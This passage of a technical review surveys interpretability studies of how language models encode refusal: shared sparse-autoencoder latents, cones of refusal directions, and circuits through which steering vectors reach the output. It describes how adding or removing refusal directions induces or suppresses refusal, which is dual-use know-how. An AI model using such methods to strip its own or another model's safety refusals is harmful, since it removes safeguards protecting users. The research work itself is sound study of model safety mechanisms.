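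They conclude that the types of refusal share a core of latents, with other latents controlling style. A direction for one type of refusal would then combine the core latents with some specialised ones. Adding any such direction could induce refusal through the core latents, while the specialised ones affect the explanation the model gives.

The size of this core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 latents, depending on the layer, were common to all 11 types. But the lowest counts they report for any pair of types are 787, 767 and 731 in the three layers. Latents common to all 11 types must also be common to every pair, so the two sets of counts can't both be right. The top 1,000 may also include many latents that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The overlap still suggests that the types share some structure, but it doesn't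 suggest that hundreds of latents cause refusal.

The labels for the latents also varied with the prompts used. A language model labelled latent 550 as harmful communications on the combined data, but as requests for unsupported media on prompts about the model's abilities. A "shared" latent is therefore one that is active in several situations, though it may not represent the same idea in all of them.

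Other studies divide the latents by their place in the computation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found separate latents for harm and refusal, and suppressing the harm latents affected refusal latents further downstream. Checking only whether directions are perpendicular can miss this kind of interaction. According to Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that some refusal latents stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. As with the backup attention heads, researchers who ablate only the latents active in the unedited model could therefore underestimate how many latents can support refusal.

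### How a refusal vector reaches the output

Directions and latents describe what an edit changes, but not which components carry the change to the output. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces those components in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Its units are attention heads, MLP blocks, and the connections from one component's output to a later component's input.

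Circuit studies usually compare runs on two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead compared a steered and an unsteered run on the same text. At each token where the two runs would continue differently, they estimated how much patching each connection would shift the choice between the two continuations. They averaged these estimates over whole responses and used them to choose a circuit C. To test it, they steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, then calculated

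faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the steered model's next token minus that of the unsteered model's next token, M is the full set of connections and ∅ is the empty set. If m is −2 without steering, 4 with ordinary steering and 3.1 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 5.1/6 = 0.85.

Circuits containing about 8 to 11 per cent of the connections reached this level in the three models. The remaining connections had a faithfulness near zero, so they could not transmit the effect by themselves. These percentages cover only connections after the steering layer, and they describe only successful steering, because the experimenters had selected responses on which steering worked.

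Cheng and colleagues then compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors in Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but about 90 per cent or more of the connections in any smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 10 per cent in Gemma. Vectors that point in different directions can therefore act through nearly the same components, at least when applied at the same layer.

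Four further experiments tested how the difference-in-means vector affects attention and the MLP blocks. The table shows how much each edit weakened steering, averaged over three models and over steering toward and away from refusal.

| What the experimenters changed | Loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Held all attention weights at their unsteered values | 8.8 points |
| Held all attention values at their unsteered values | 64.0 points |
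| Removed only the vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 points |
| Removed only the vector's direct effect on MLP blocks | 45.2 points |

The refusal vector therefore mostly changes what the attention heads transmit, not which tokens they attend to. Cheng and colleagues examined this by passing the vector through the value and output matrices of individual heads and comparing the results with the unembedding vectors. The results for one head in Gemma consistently matched words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition". Some heads gave interpretable words even when the steering vector itself did not, although the published words were selected from longer lists.

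Attention weights play a small role in this experiment, but they could still be important when a model refuses without steering. To recognise a harmful request, the model first has to gather information from the prompt, and the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B attend to the instruction. Steering inserts a refusal signal at every token position, so it may matter less where later heads attend. The experiment explains how an inserted signal spreads, but it doesn't show how the model produces one from a prompt.

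Two other studies examine unsteered refusals. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ablated heads and neurons that respond to harmful content and found that the contribution of a separate set of refusal heads fell rapidly, much more than when it ablated random components. This supports a route from detecting harm to refusing, but the test measured the refusal heads' contribution, and other components may still produce a refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that relatively few heads contributed strongly to the directions for either kind of refusal. Late MLP blocks also contributed, and the paper does not present the heads as a complete circuit.

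### Which claims conflict?

| Unit | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Adding it induces refusal and removing it suppresses refusal of harmful requests | Whether other directions work too |
| Cone | Many directions within it have both effects | Whether the model has several mechanisms or one readout that many directions can change |
| Latents | Types of refusal share some latents and differ in others | Which shared latents cause refusal |
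| Components | About a tenth of the later connections carry most of the effect of steering | How the model produces refusals without steering |

These studies partly answer different questions, one of which is how many directions are enough to control refusal. A single direction is often enough for refusals of harmful requests, which agrees with the steering-dimensionality results of Wang and colleagues. It isn't enough for every type of refusal. Removing a safety direction left many non-safety refusals, and even five dimensions failed to control refusals when the model was instructed to refuse everything.

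The cones show that many directions can control refusal. This contradicts the claim that refusal has only one direction, but not the finding that one direction is sufficient. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes more principal components to explain 80 per cent of the variance in activations during over-refusal than during refusals of harmful requests. Some of that variance may come from the subject of the request, so the number of components doesn't tell us how many directions control refusal.

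The interpretations do conflict on how many directions the model uses when nobody intervenes. Wollschläger and colleagues infer several mechanisms from directions that don't affect one another's representation. Cheng and colleagues weaken that inference by showing that vectors with low cosine similarity can act through nearly the same circuit. They don't refute it, because they did not test whether their three vectors were representationally independent.

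A direct test would apply representationally independent directions at the same layer, find a circuit for each and swap the circuits. If each circuit transmitted the effects of the other directions, the directions would be separate in the activations but share a route to the output. If the swaps failed while each direction still worked through its own circuit, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

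A steering experiment shows only how the model responds to steering. To study ordinary refusals, a researcher could use pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful and patch the coordinate along each direction from one request into the other. Comparing these effects with the effect of patching the whole state would show how much of the natural difference each direction accounts for. If a direction works well for steering but its coordinate hardly differs between the two requests, it probably doesn't explain why the model refuses one and answers the other.
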